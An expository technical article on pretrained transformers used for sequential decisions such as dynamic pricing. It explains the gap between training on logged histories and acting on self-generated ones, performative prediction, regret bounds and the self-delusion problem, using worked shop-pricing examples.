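# Performative feedback and out-of-distribution failure in pretrained transformers used for sequential decisions

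## How transformers learn to make decisions from logged data

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence and predicts an item in it, usually the next one. The sequence can be text, as in language models, or a record of decisions that lists each situation, the action somebody took and the result. A network trained on many such records will produce an action when given an unfinished one, and an engineer can connect that output to a game, a robot or a price list so that the action is carried out. The network's predictions don't change the log it trains on, but once the network acts, its actions affect the data it reads next.

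### A shop that sets one price a day

Suppose a shopkeeper sells one product and sets its price each morning, knowing a few things about the day ahead, such as the weekday and the weather. By evening, the shopkeeper knows how many units customers bought at that price, but not how many they would have bought at another. Economists call this dynamic pricing. It is a sequential decision problem, which means a series of choices in which each result can inform the next choice. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) treats dynamic pricing as the standard field problem for reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards, typically by trial and error), because the trials involve real customers and a bad price loses revenue.

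*Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation that fits the shop and many similar problems. On day $t$ the decision-maker observes a context $X_t$, takes an action $a_t$ (the price) and then observes an outcome $o_t$ (the demand). When choosing $a_t$, the decision-maker has the history $H_t$, which consists of the context, price and demand of each earlier day, in order, followed by $X_t$.

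A policy is a rule that maps the history $H_t$ to the next action $a_t$. When the policy is a transformer with weights $\theta$, the action is $a_t = \mathrm{TF}_\theta(H_t)$. We write $\gamma$ for the facts about the market that the policy is not given, mainly the demand curve, which gives the average sales at each price.

The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. If $r(X_t, a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ and $a_t^*$ is the action that maximises it, then over $T$ days

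$$\text{Regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( r(X_t, a_t^*) - r(X_t, a_t) \big)\right].$$

Suppose a shop sells an average of $20 - 2p$ units a day at a price of $p$ euros. Its average daily revenue is $p(20 - 2p)$, which peaks at 50 euros when the price is 5. A price of 4 brings in 48 euros, so the regret, or revenue lost relative to the best price, is 2 euros a day. A price of 8 brings in 32 euros, for a regret of 18. A shopkeeper who charges 4 euros for thirty days has a total regret of 60 euros and cannot discover it from those sales. Rawat traces this observation to Rothschild, who pointed out in 1974 that a seller who always charges the price that has looked best so far can keep charging a poor one forever.

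The shop faces a bandit problem: it repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns only the payoff of the option it chose. In a bandit problem, today's price doesn't affect tomorrow's situation. When actions do change the next situation, as when a robot moves its arm, the problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states and probabilities of moving between them that depend on the action. Wang and colleagues study only problems without such transitions. This restriction is useful because a researcher can usually calculate the best price directly in a simulated market of this kind.

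The logging policy is the rule that a person or program used to choose the actions in the training data. If a business owner charged 4 euros from January to November and 6 in December, the log holds no evidence about a price of 9 euros. Researchers often simulate thousands of markets, use a simple function $f$ as the logging policy to set prices (at random, for instance), and record what happens.

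A network trained on that many markets can adapt to a new one in two ways. One is further training, which changes $\theta$. The other is in-context learning, in which the weights stay fixed and the network adapts only through the history in its input. On its first day in a new shop, the network can base its price only on what was typical of its training markets. Ten days later, its input also includes ten prices and ten sales figures, and the same weights can produce a better price. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this gain in-context improvement. The usual explanation, which the survey presents as a hypothesis, is that training has produced a learning algorithm within the network's ordinary computation.

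### Three designs

Designs differ mainly in what the network takes as input and which action it is trained to predict. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) interleaves situations, actions and returns-to-go, where the return-to-go is the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the recorded episode. The network takes the last $K$ steps as input and, at each situation, predicts the action in the log. This is close to behaviour cloning, which is supervised training to copy recorded actions, except that the input also includes how well the rest of the episode went.

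When the model is used, the episode's return isn't yet known, so the user supplies a target. The shopkeeper might request 1,500 euros over thirty days. After a first day that earns 48, the software lowers the target to 1,452 and has the model choose the next price. The hope is that the log contains both good and bad months, and that requesting a good month will produce the prices that went with good months. This fails if those months were merely lucky. Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a log of random walks on a graph. Some of the walks include efficient stretches, and a request for the highest possible return can lead the model to join these stretches into a shortest path.

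Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, train a transformer to imitate the process of learning. They run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and save each run from its first poor attempts to its final competence. The transformer then reads a stretch of a run and predicts the source algorithm's next action, including its mistakes. Because the source algorithm improves during the run, accurate prediction requires the transformer to output a slightly better policy than the one in the preceding history. This works only if the stretch is long enough to show improvement, which in their tasks means several episodes. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) notes that learning histories can run to millions of steps, while a transformer's computation grows with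 the square of the input length. In use, the transformer needs no target return and starts with an empty history, which it fills by acting.

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT. For each training task, the researchers assemble a small dataset of interactions, choose a situation, and train the network to predict the optimal action there, rather than the action that was logged. The interactions can come from random behaviour, an expert or some other algorithm, and need not include the optimal action. The training loss covers every initial portion of the dataset, so the network learns to predict from one interaction, from two, and so on up to the full set. In a new task, DPT can work offline from a dataset that someone else collected, taking the action it rates most probable.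 Online, it starts with an empty dataset, samples actions from its predicted probabilities, and adds the results to the dataset after each episode.

For the shop, a Decision Transformer would learn to predict the price the owner charged, given how the month turned out. Algorithm Distillation would predict the price a learning algorithm tried next. DPT would predict the price that earns the most, so its training data must include that price for each market. In a simulation, the researcher can easily calculate it because they wrote the demand curve. When the optimal action is unknown, Lee and colleagues suggest finding it by running a strong, possibly slow algorithm on each training task. Wang and colleagues train on optimal prices in simulated markets. *Constrained Triple-Head Price Optimization (C3PO) Network for Discrete-Choice Models* (2026) also trains a pricing network on labelled optimal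 prices, with past pairs of price and revenue as its context.

### Three ways in which acting changes the data

Once a trained network sets the shop's prices, the history it reads from the second day on contains its own choices. Wang and colleagues write $\mathcal{P}_{\gamma,f}$ for the distribution of training examples, in which the logging function $f$ chose the past actions, and $\mathcal{P}_{\gamma,\mathrm{TF}_\theta}$ for the distribution in use, in which the network chose them. The two can differ even if the market $\gamma$ is the same, with the same customers and the same randomness in demand. If $f$ picked prices at random between 2 and 9 euros, prices in a typical training history vary widely. A network that settles near 5 after three days will, by day twenty, be reading a history of almost identical prices. Training may have contained almost no histories like this, which would make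 the input out of distribution. Some gap of this kind is expected with DPT's labels, because a network that gets better at naming the optimal price will produce histories that look less like random pricing. These self-generated histories arise within a single task, without any change in the network's weights or in how customers behave.

A retraining loop works more slowly. At the end of the quarter, the shop adds its sales records to the training set and trains a new version of the network. If the old version never charged more than 6 euros, the new records contain no evidence about a price of 7 euros, and the next version has the same gap. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) gives the examples of a lender that learns about repayment only from people who received a loan and an employer that learns about skill only from people it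 hired. The paper also states that this kind of loop exists only if the decisions affect which records enter the training set. A company that retrains every week on data that would have arrived anyway has no feedback of this kind.

People and markets can also respond to the policy. Pagan and colleagues classify these responses by what the decision affects. A decision can change who uses the system, as when speakers with a foreign accent stop using a voice assistant that misunderstands them and so disappear from its data. A news recommender can change its readers' opinions. A high interest rate can itself make a borrower more likely to default. In the shop, a week of discounts may lead customers to expect a lower normal price.

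Such responses change the decision problem. Zou, Li and Zheng (2026), in *Pricing Today, Shaping Tomorrow*, consider a service provider whose outstanding orders lengthen the delivery time it quotes, so each sale makes the offer less attractive to later customers who value speed. In their model, the probabilities of moving to each next state depend on whether the customer buys, and the seller doesn't know these probabilities in advance. A sale is then worth its price plus what they call the purchase shadow, the difference it makes to expected future revenue. Suppose each sale in the shop reduced later revenue by 2 euros. The best price would be 6 euros, which maximises $(p - 2)(20 - 2p)$, and a policy that had learned the old optimum of 5 euros would charge too little. Because sales now affect future states, the problem is a Markov decision process rather than a bandit, and regret must be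 defined differently. Zou and colleagues compare the learner's total revenue with that of an ideal seller, each measured over the sequence of states that its own prices produce.

Environment shift differs from feedback because it would have occurred even if someone else had set the prices. A rival closes, or a recession begins, and demand changes whatever the shop charges. The new shop may also be unlike any market in the simulator. *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (2026) studies shift over time, in which the parameters linking price and context to demand may drift in ways the firm does not know. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction when they list how training and use can differ. The tasks may differ, and separately the histories may differ because the network itself collected them.

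In practice, the two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart. A shop that raised its prices in the month a competitor opened cannot tell from its sales records alone how much of the drop in sales each event caused. A network may also handle one kind of change but not the other. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) argues that if the tasks never changed during the training histories, a network trained with Algorithm Distillation may learn to keep relying on whatever earned well earlier, which works poorly once the market changes.

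### Performative prediction

Performative prediction is the general theory of data that depend on the model. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something by being spoken, such as "I apologise". *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into machine learning with the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which raises the risk. A prediction can also make itself false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation service that recommends the fastest road out of a concert and so fills it with cars.

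Ordinary supervised learning assumes one fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a map from models to distributions: $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution that results when somebody puts the model with weights $\theta$ to use. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a data point $z$, its performative risk is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

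The weights affect both the model's predictions and the data distribution, so a model can be best in two senses. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that it would itself induce. A performatively stable model $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ has the lowest loss of any model on the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})$ that it induces, so retraining on that distribution leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining reaches a stable model only under certain conditions.

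In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the stable model differs from the optimal one. A coin carries a label $x$, either $+1$ or $-1$. The model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and the forecast influences the coin, which lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$. When $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, the stable model has $\theta = 0.25$. For coins labeled $+1$, it forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model has $\theta = \tfrac13$. For the same coins, it forecasts 83% when the true figure is 77%, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call reducing the loss by influencing the outcome steering, in contrast to learning.

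They also point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. To check stability, an analyst collects data under the current model, fits the best model to those data, and sees whether it outperforms the current one. Checking optimality would require knowing how every other model would perform on data that nobody has collected. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data collected under it never contradict it even when a better model exists. The basic theory also assumes that $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ has no memory, so the same model always produces the same distribution. Customers who remember last month's discount break that assumption, and Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions that give the environment a state.

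Wang and colleagues connect this to transformers that act. Each data point is a history paired with the best action to take after it. Because the history contains the network's own actions, the distribution of these pairs depends on $\theta$ even in a market where customers don't react to anything. The loss is the error in predicting the best price, not revenue, and a policy with the lowest loss need not have the lowest regret. Ordinary training measures this loss on $\mathcal{P}_{\gamma,f}$, the distribution of histories that the logging policy produces, but the shop will face $\mathcal{P}_{\gamma,\mathrm{TF}_\theta}$, the distribution that the transformer produces.

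## Why low error on logged data does not guarantee low error in use

Researchers usually test a trained pricing network by measuring its error on simulated markets held back from training. This detects a network that has only memorised its training data. But the logging policy also set the prices in the held-back markets, so the test shows only how well the network predicts the best price after that policy's decisions. In the shop, the network has to predict the best price from a history of prices it chose itself.

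### Two losses that differ in one line

Wang and colleagues make the difference precise by specifying how a history is generated. The process first draws a market $\gamma$ at random, then repeats four steps every day.

| Step on day $\tau$ | Logged history (training) | Self-generated history (use) |
|---|---|---|
| Context arrives | $X_\tau \sim \mathbb{P}_\gamma$ | the same |
| Somebody acts | $a_\tau = f(H_\tau)$ | $a_\tau = \mathrm{TF}_\theta(H_\tau)$ |
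| Outcome follows | $o_\tau \sim \mathbb{P}_\gamma(\cdot \mid X_\tau, a_\tau)$ | the same |
| History grows | append $a_\tau, o_\tau, X_{\tau+1}$ | the same |

Only the second line differs. The label the network must predict, $a_t^*$, is the best price for this market and today's context, regardless of who set the earlier prices.

Let $\ell$ measure the error of a single prediction, for instance the squared distance from the best price. Write $L_g(h)$ for the expected total error of a rule $h$ on histories whose actions came from a rule $g$:

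$$L_g(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(H_t,a_t^*)\sim \mathcal{P}_{\gamma,g}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(h(H_t),\,a_t^*\big)\right].$$

The training loss is $L_f(\mathrm{TF}_\theta)$, which researchers estimate from a finite sample. The loss in use is $L_{\mathrm{TF}_\theta}(\mathrm{TF}_\theta)$, where the network is both the rule under test and the source of the histories.

Revenue depends on the loss in use. In the shop where the best price is 5 euros, a price of $p$ earns $2(p-5)^2$ euros a day less than the best price, so regret is exactly twice the total squared error in use. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, for pricing with a smooth demand curve, regret is at most a constant times the loss in use. A low training loss does not limit regret in this way.

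A mistake that hardly affects training loss can be common in use. Suppose the shop can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 euros, and the logging policy picks one of these prices at random each day. The probability that the price is 5 euros on all ten days of a history is one in $5^{10}$, or about one in 9.8 million, so a training set of 100,000 markets almost certainly contains no such history. The network could respond to every such history with a price of 3 euros, and its training loss would hardly change. But if the network charges 5 euros with probability 0.9 each day in use, about 35% of its ten-day histories will have a price of 5 euros throughout.

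### What a log can teach

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) gives the best-known guarantee for transformers trained this way. It distinguishes the algorithm that produced the histories from the "expert" that supplied the labels. Given enough data and capacity, the network learns to imitate the expert's average recommendation after each history.

When the histories and labels come from the same algorithm, as in Algorithm Distillation, the difference in total reward between the copy and the original is at most

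$$c\,T^2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. In this formula $n$ is the number of logged sequences, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many distinguishable rules the network could represent, $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains even with the best weights, and $c$ is a constant. Rewards lie between $-1$ and 1. With more data and a capable enough network the gap shrinks towards zero. A good copy also acts like the original, so the histories it generates resemble the log. Moeini and colleagues describe this as behaviour cloning in which the thing cloned is a learning algorithm. The guarantee offers no route past the original, though. Lin, Bai and Mei note that if the logged algorithm performs poorly, no number of sequences will make the copy good.

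DPT avoids this ceiling by using optimal actions as labels. The rule it learns is then posterior sampling, which draws one possible world from current beliefs and takes the best action for it. This works in principle even if the logs come from a poor algorithm. But the logged histories now differ from those that the learned rule will produce, and the bound acquires a factor $\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}$, where

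$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{s=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_s \mid H_s)}{f(a_s \mid H_s)}\right].$$

The numerator is the probability that the target rule $\pi$ takes an action, the denominator is the probability that the logging policy takes it, and the average runs over histories that the target rule produces. (If the labels are only estimates of the optimal actions, a further error term appears.)

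In the shop, suppose the target rule charges 5 euros with probability 0.9 and the logging policy charges it with probability 0.2. Each day at that price then contributes a ratio of 4.5, and ten in a row give $4.5^{10}$, or about 3.4 million. The average is lower because the target rule sometimes picks another price. If it spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other four prices, the average ratio is 4.0625 a day, which gives $\mathcal{R} \approx 1.2$ million after ten days and 1.5 trillion after twenty. The bound contains $\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}$, which is about 1,100 for ten days. Since the statistical error falls with the square root of $n$, the same guarantee for ten-day sequences needs 1.2 million times as many of them as it would if the logging policy matched the target rule. If the target rule sometimes charges a price that the logging policy never charges, $\mathcal{R}$ is infinite.

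The factor $\mathcal{R}$ comes entirely from the change of histories. Lin, Bai and Mei remark that standard analysis gives a bound without $\mathcal{R}$ if the learned rule is judged on logged histories instead. They add that a better logging policy can help, because its choices overlap more with those of the target rule.

Wang and colleagues take the exponential growth as a sign that earlier theory leaves the problem unresolved. They are right that a bound this large guarantees nothing, but it doesn't show that the network will fail, since an upper bound can be far above the true error. These bounds are loose even in the matched case. For a transformer that copies LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm that favours options with uncertain payoffs, Lin, Bai and Mei find that $\log \mathcal{N}$ grows at most like $T^{3.5}$. Leaving out constants and several other factors, the bound then becomes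 informative only with about $T^{5.5}$ sequences, which is 100 billion for 100 steps.

### Putting the network's own histories into training

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, Algorithm 1, which trains the network for $M$ rounds on $n$ fresh simulated markets per round. In the first $M_0$ rounds, the logging policy sets every price, as in ordinary DPT training. After that, it sets the prices in only a fraction $\kappa$ of the markets. In the others, the current network sets them day by day, and the simulator supplies each day's best price as the label. The network trains on both groups, and the updated network generates its share of the histories in the next round. Typical settings are $M = 130$, $M_0 = 50$ and $\kappa = 1/3$.

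The training data still includes some logged histories because histories the network generates itself take longer to produce. The scheme resembles DAgger, with the simulator as the expert, and it lowered regret in the reported experiments. It requires knowing the best action after any history the network might reach, and real sales records don't contain that information.

Their Proposition 3.2 explains why the mixture should help. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the earlier version that generated the network's share of the data and $\hat\theta$ the version that comes out of training. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in use is at most

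$$\hat L + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Comp}}{nT}} + O\!\left(\kappa T\, W_1(f,\hat\theta) + (1-\kappa)\,T\, W_1(\tilde\theta,\hat\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{nT}}\right).$$

The first term is the error observed on the training mixture. The second allows for overfitting and grows with $\mathrm{Comp}$, a measure of how flexible the network is. The last allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. The bound also includes two distances between distributions of histories, averaged over markets. $W_1(f,\hat\theta)$ compares the logged histories with those the final network will produce, and its weight is proportional to the logged share $\kappa$. $W_1(\tilde\theta,\hat\theta)$ compares the histories of the earlier version with those of the final one. If the network changes little between rounds, this distance is small, and a lower $\kappa$ gives a tighter bound.

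$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the shop, turning random prices into the 90% policy takes an average shift of 1.05 euros a day, or 10.5 euros over ten days, whereas $\mathcal{R}$ was 1.2 million. Unlike $\mathcal{R}$, $W_1$ also stays finite when the policy uses a price missing from the log, such as 7 euros, because 7 euros is only one euro from 6.

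The drawback of this gentler measure is a constant hidden in the $O(\cdot)$. The proof assumes that a small change in the history changes the network's error at most proportionately, and it multiplies both distances by the constant of proportionality. Wang and colleagues warn that this constant could be very large for a transformer, and they offer the bound to illustrate what matters, not to predict error. The constant is large, for example, in a network that prices sensibly after nine varied days but absurdly after nine identical ones.

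The derivation also needs two corrections. It treats the $nT$ histories as independent, but the $T$ histories from one market are successive extensions of each other. Only the $n$ markets are independent, so a safe bound has $n$ in place of $nT$ in the denominators. The inequality also compares a total over $T$ days with a daily average. Averaging both sides removes the factor $T$ in front of the distances. Neither correction changes the qualitative conclusion about $\kappa$. But the argument for a low $\kappa$ relies on successive versions of the network becoming similar, which the proposition doesn't show.

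### One ideal rule for every log

Another result in the same paper seems to make the whole problem disappear. Define $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ as the rule that gives, after every history, the answer with the lowest expected error:

$$\mathrm{Alg}^*(H) = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a, a^*) \mid H\big].$$

To apply it, one weights each possible market by how common it is and by how probable the sales would be in that market at the prices charged. With squared error, the answer is the weighted average of the best prices in those markets. The probability of the prices themselves does not affect the weights, as long as the logging policy used no information about the market beyond the history.

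Since $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ gives the best answer after each history, it also has the lowest average error over any collection of histories. That is, $L_g(\mathrm{Alg}^*) \le L_g(h)$ for every rule $h$ and every source of actions $g$ (Proposition 4.1). The same rule therefore minimizes error on both random logs and self-generated histories. With unlimited data, enough capacity and logs that include every kind of history that arises in use, training on logged data alone would produce $\mathrm{Alg}^*$.

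So if a real network does worse than $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ on its own histories, one of these conditions has failed, or the optimiser has stopped short of the minimum. The ten days at 5 euros are an example of finite data, because random pricing can produce such histories but does so far too rarely for them to appear among 100,000 markets. If the owner never charged 7 euros, the log contains no histories with that price, however long it is. When capacity is limited, a small network cannot be accurate on every history, and training favours accuracy on those that are common in the log. Algorithm 1 can help with each of these problems by supplying the histories the network will need and giving them more weight.

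The gap between the two losses has another source, however, which would remain even for a perfect network. Adding and subtracting the loss of $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ splits the gap in two. Write $E_g = L_g(\mathrm{TF}_\theta) - L_g(\mathrm{Alg}^*)$ for the network's excess error over the ideal rule on histories from $g$. Then

$$L_{\mathrm{TF}_\theta}(\mathrm{TF}_\theta) - L_f(\mathrm{TF}_\theta) = \big[E_{\mathrm{TF}_\theta} - E_f\big] + \big[L_{\mathrm{TF}_\theta}(\mathrm{Alg}^*) - L_f(\mathrm{Alg}^*)\big].$$

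The first bracket reflects the network's shortcomings. The second depends on how much can be inferred about the market from the histories, and better training on the same labels won't necessarily reduce it.

Suppose the shop is in one of two equally likely markets, with a best price of 4 euros in one and 6 in the other. Demand has no randomness, and the two markets sell the same quantity only at a price of 5. Under squared error, $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ charges the average, 5 euros, on the first day. Sales at that price are the same in both markets, so it still can't tell which market it is in and charges 5 on all thirty days, for a total squared error of 30. On random logs, the same rule identifies the market as soon as the history contains any other price, and its expected total error is 1.25. The rule is ideal in the sense of Proposition 4.1, but its loss in use is 24 times its loss on the log.

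A rule that charges 4 euros on the first day, whatever the evidence, and follows $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ afterwards does better in use. Its expected squared error is 2 on the first day and zero from then on. Wang and colleagues conclude from Proposition 4.1 that $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ also minimises the loss in use, but in this example it does not. The proposition compares rules on the same histories, while in use each rule produces its own. In performative prediction terms, $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ is performatively stable, because retraining on its own histories gives no reason to change it, but it need not be performatively optimal.

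### Whether the retraining settles down

Algorithm 1 trains each version of the transformer on histories generated by the previous version. Each new version produces new histories, for which a different version might be best, so in principle the process could continue forever. The classical conditions that rule this out include a strongly convex loss, but a transformer's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. Wang and colleagues saw no such instability in their experiments. Their proposed explanation, Claim 3.1, is that the problem doesn't arise when the class of prediction functions is rich enough.

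Their argument factorises the data distribution. If $X$ is the history and $Y$ the best action, then

$$\mathcal{P}_{X,Y}(\theta) = \mathcal{P}_X(\theta)\cdot \mathcal{P}_{Y\mid X}.$$

The weights affect which histories occur, but not the distribution of the best action given a history. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The data from every version of the model therefore have the same ideal rule, and any weights $\theta^*$ that reproduce it are optimal at every round. This argument assumes that the model class contains the ideal rule and that data are unlimited.

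Under those conditions, a stronger result than theirs holds if each round also finds an exact minimum and the best answer after every history is unique. The first day has no past prices, so after one round on its own data the network gives the ideal first-day answer. In the next round, every history it generates begins with that action, so it learns the ideal second-day answer for exactly the histories it will encounter. Each later round extends this to the next day, so after at most $T$ rounds the network behaves like $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ on every day, even without any logged data. If the mixture keeps some logged histories and the logging policy can produce every history, a single round is enough.

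Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, and "rich enough" is not quantified. The condition on capacity is essential. Suppose a model can output only one number $\theta$, whatever its input. The right answer is always 1 for input A and always 0 for input B. Suppose also that using the model brings in only B inputs when $\theta$ is above one half and only A inputs otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although the right answer to each input never changes. With a separate output for each input, the model would learn both answers and stop changing. This adapts an example from *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) showing that a stable model may not exist. Claim 3.1 is best read as a plausible explanation of why the experiments went smoothly, and it can't be used to tell in advance whether a given network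 is large enough.

Farina and Perdomo also prove a result that requires neither a rich class nor any assumption about how the data respond. If the training procedure has low regret over its rounds, meaning that no single fixed model would have had much lower loss on the data that arrived, then a random mixture of all the versions it produced is approximately stable. A shop could apply this by drawing one saved version at random each time it uses the system. For a transformer, the hard part is showing that training has low regret. As with $\mathrm{Alg}^*$, stability would not imply a low loss in use.

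### How well the word "performative" fits

Perdomo and colleagues use "performative" for cases where "the prediction influences the target", as in their example of a bank whose forecast raises the risk of default. But in the setting of Wang and colleagues, demand at each price stays the same, and so does the best price. Charging 5 euros today changes only the network's input tomorrow.

The formal definition is broader than the slogan, because it requires a map from weights to data distributions, and Farina and Perdomo say explicitly that this map may affect inputs as well as outcomes. A policy that generates its own histories meets this definition. In one respect, a simulated market that starts afresh each time fits better than the social examples, because it has no memory, as the basic theory requires.

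The label "performative" still makes the problem sound harder than it is. Perdomo and colleagues generally assume that the decision-maker doesn't know the map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ and can learn about it only by deploying models. A researcher with a simulator can generate data from any version of the network before any customer sees it. The best action after each history is also fixed, so the central conflict in their coin example, between forecasting the outcome and influencing it, does not arise. The useful part of their framework is the distinction between stability and optimality, which shows the limits of Proposition 4.1. Otherwise, the network's influence on its own inputs is a familiar problem in imitation learning, where DAgger addresses it without this vocabulary. If the network's prices cause lasting changes in customers' behaviour, the stronger sense of "performative" applies,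 and the factorisation behind Claim 3.1 can fail.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Later work has changed the training target, the data or the assumptions, but the difficulty with unfamiliar histories remains. In *OMGPT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to problems such as resource allocation and queueing control. They say the loss in use is hard to minimise, even approximately, partly because the histories depend on the rule being optimised. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a regret bound for tasks that change over time. The bound requires no assumption about how much the training tasks changed, but it does require a sufficiently large model and dataset, as in the reading of Proposition 4.1.

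Another approach is to train on regret directly, so that the training objective is the quantity that matters in use instead of prediction error on another agent's histories. Moeini and colleagues cite a proof that a language model trained to minimise regret on enough trajectories can achieve no-regret learning in use, meaning that its average regret per step tends to zero.

*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) keeps ordinary next-token prediction but perturbs the training data. In its example, a transformer predicts sequences of 512 bits in which ones have a probability of one third in the first half and two thirds in the second. Training only on such sequences does nothing to ensure that the model does well on others. The robust version also trains on sequences from a Pólya urn, in which the chance that the next bit is a one equals the share of ones so far. The training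 loss leaves out the start of each urn sequence, up to the first point where regret crosses a threshold, so the transformer can learn how to continue after an unusual beginning without learning to predict one. Unlike in Algorithm 1, which trains a network on the results of its own choices, the model's predictions have no effect on the bits it is trained on.

In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) give the closest successor to the bound of Lin, Bai and Mei. Their transformer predicts the total future reward of each action, assuming the best choices afterwards, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It learns from logged rewards, so it doesn't need labels of the optimal action and can do better than the policy that produced the log. The bound accounts for environment shift separately, with a constant that limits how much more common a task can be in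 use than in training.

The newer bound replaces the ratio $\mathcal{R}$ with a coverage constant $\mathcal{L}$, which is one divided by the probability of the rarest combination of history and next action that the logging policy can produce. Its main statistical term is of order $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}\,T^2 n^{-1/4}$. The paper cautions that its assumptions do not guarantee a small $\mathcal{L}$ when the space of histories is large. In the shop with five random prices, $\mathcal{L}$ is at least $5^{10}$ after ten days even if sales are entirely predictable. Its square root is then at least 3,125, nearly three times the 1,100 from the older bound. The newer bound also falls more slowly with data, and cancelling a factor of 3,125 at the rate $n^{-1/4}$ would take about 95 trillion times as many sequences.

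The new method therefore requires less information in the labels, but the exponential dependence on the horizon remains. Lin, Xiong and colleagues describe the $T^2$ as a conservative worst case, not a proven limit on what such methods can achieve. Sharper rates exist for problems with a small, fixed set of states, because data can be pooled across the many histories that lead to the same state. Improving the exponent under the same assumptions is an open problem for a transformer that reads the whole history.

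## When the model mistakes its own actions, or luck, for evidence

A longer and more varied log would, in principle, fix many of the errors described so far, but not two others, which can occur even when a network predicts the log perfectly. The first occurs when the person who made the log knew something that the log leaves out, because the model will later treat its own choices as though they reflected the same knowledge. The second occurs when a model asked for a high reward copies decisions that earned one by luck.

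### Two boxes and a coin toss

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the first error self-delusion and explains it with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is opens that box. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew where the prize was.

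Half the records in this log are "box 1, prize" and the other half are "box 2, prize". A model trained on them learns that the expert is equally likely to open either box, and that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. Both statements are true, and no model without access to the hidden information could predict the expert better.

When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so sampling a box from its own predictions amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose it picks box 1. Its input now looks exactly like the start of a record in which the expert opened box 1, so it predicts the prize with probability 1, although the correct probability is 1/2.

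The mistake is in the inference from the action to the hidden fact. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the player opens. Conditioning on the action, as one does with any other observation, gives

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1)=\frac{P(a=1\mid\theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(a=1\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}=\frac{1\cdot\frac12}{1\cdot\frac12+0\cdot\frac12}=1.$$

This is correct when the expert opened the box, because the prize's location determined the expert's choice. It didn't determine the coin toss. Researchers in causal inference write $\mathrm{do}(a)$ for an action that somebody imposes from outside, and they call such an action an intervention. The calculation then uses the probability with which the coin picks box 1, which is 1/2 wherever the prize is:

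$$P(\theta=1\mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))=\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac12}{\frac12\cdot\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac12}=\frac12.$$

The predicted chance of a prize is therefore $1\cdot\frac12+0\cdot\frac12=\frac12$. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the same distinction with a lawn sprinkler. A farmer who sees the sprinkler running can infer something about the season only if he didn't turn it on himself.

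Once the player has also seen an outcome $o$, conditioning on the action gives

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta),$$

and intervening gives

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta).$$

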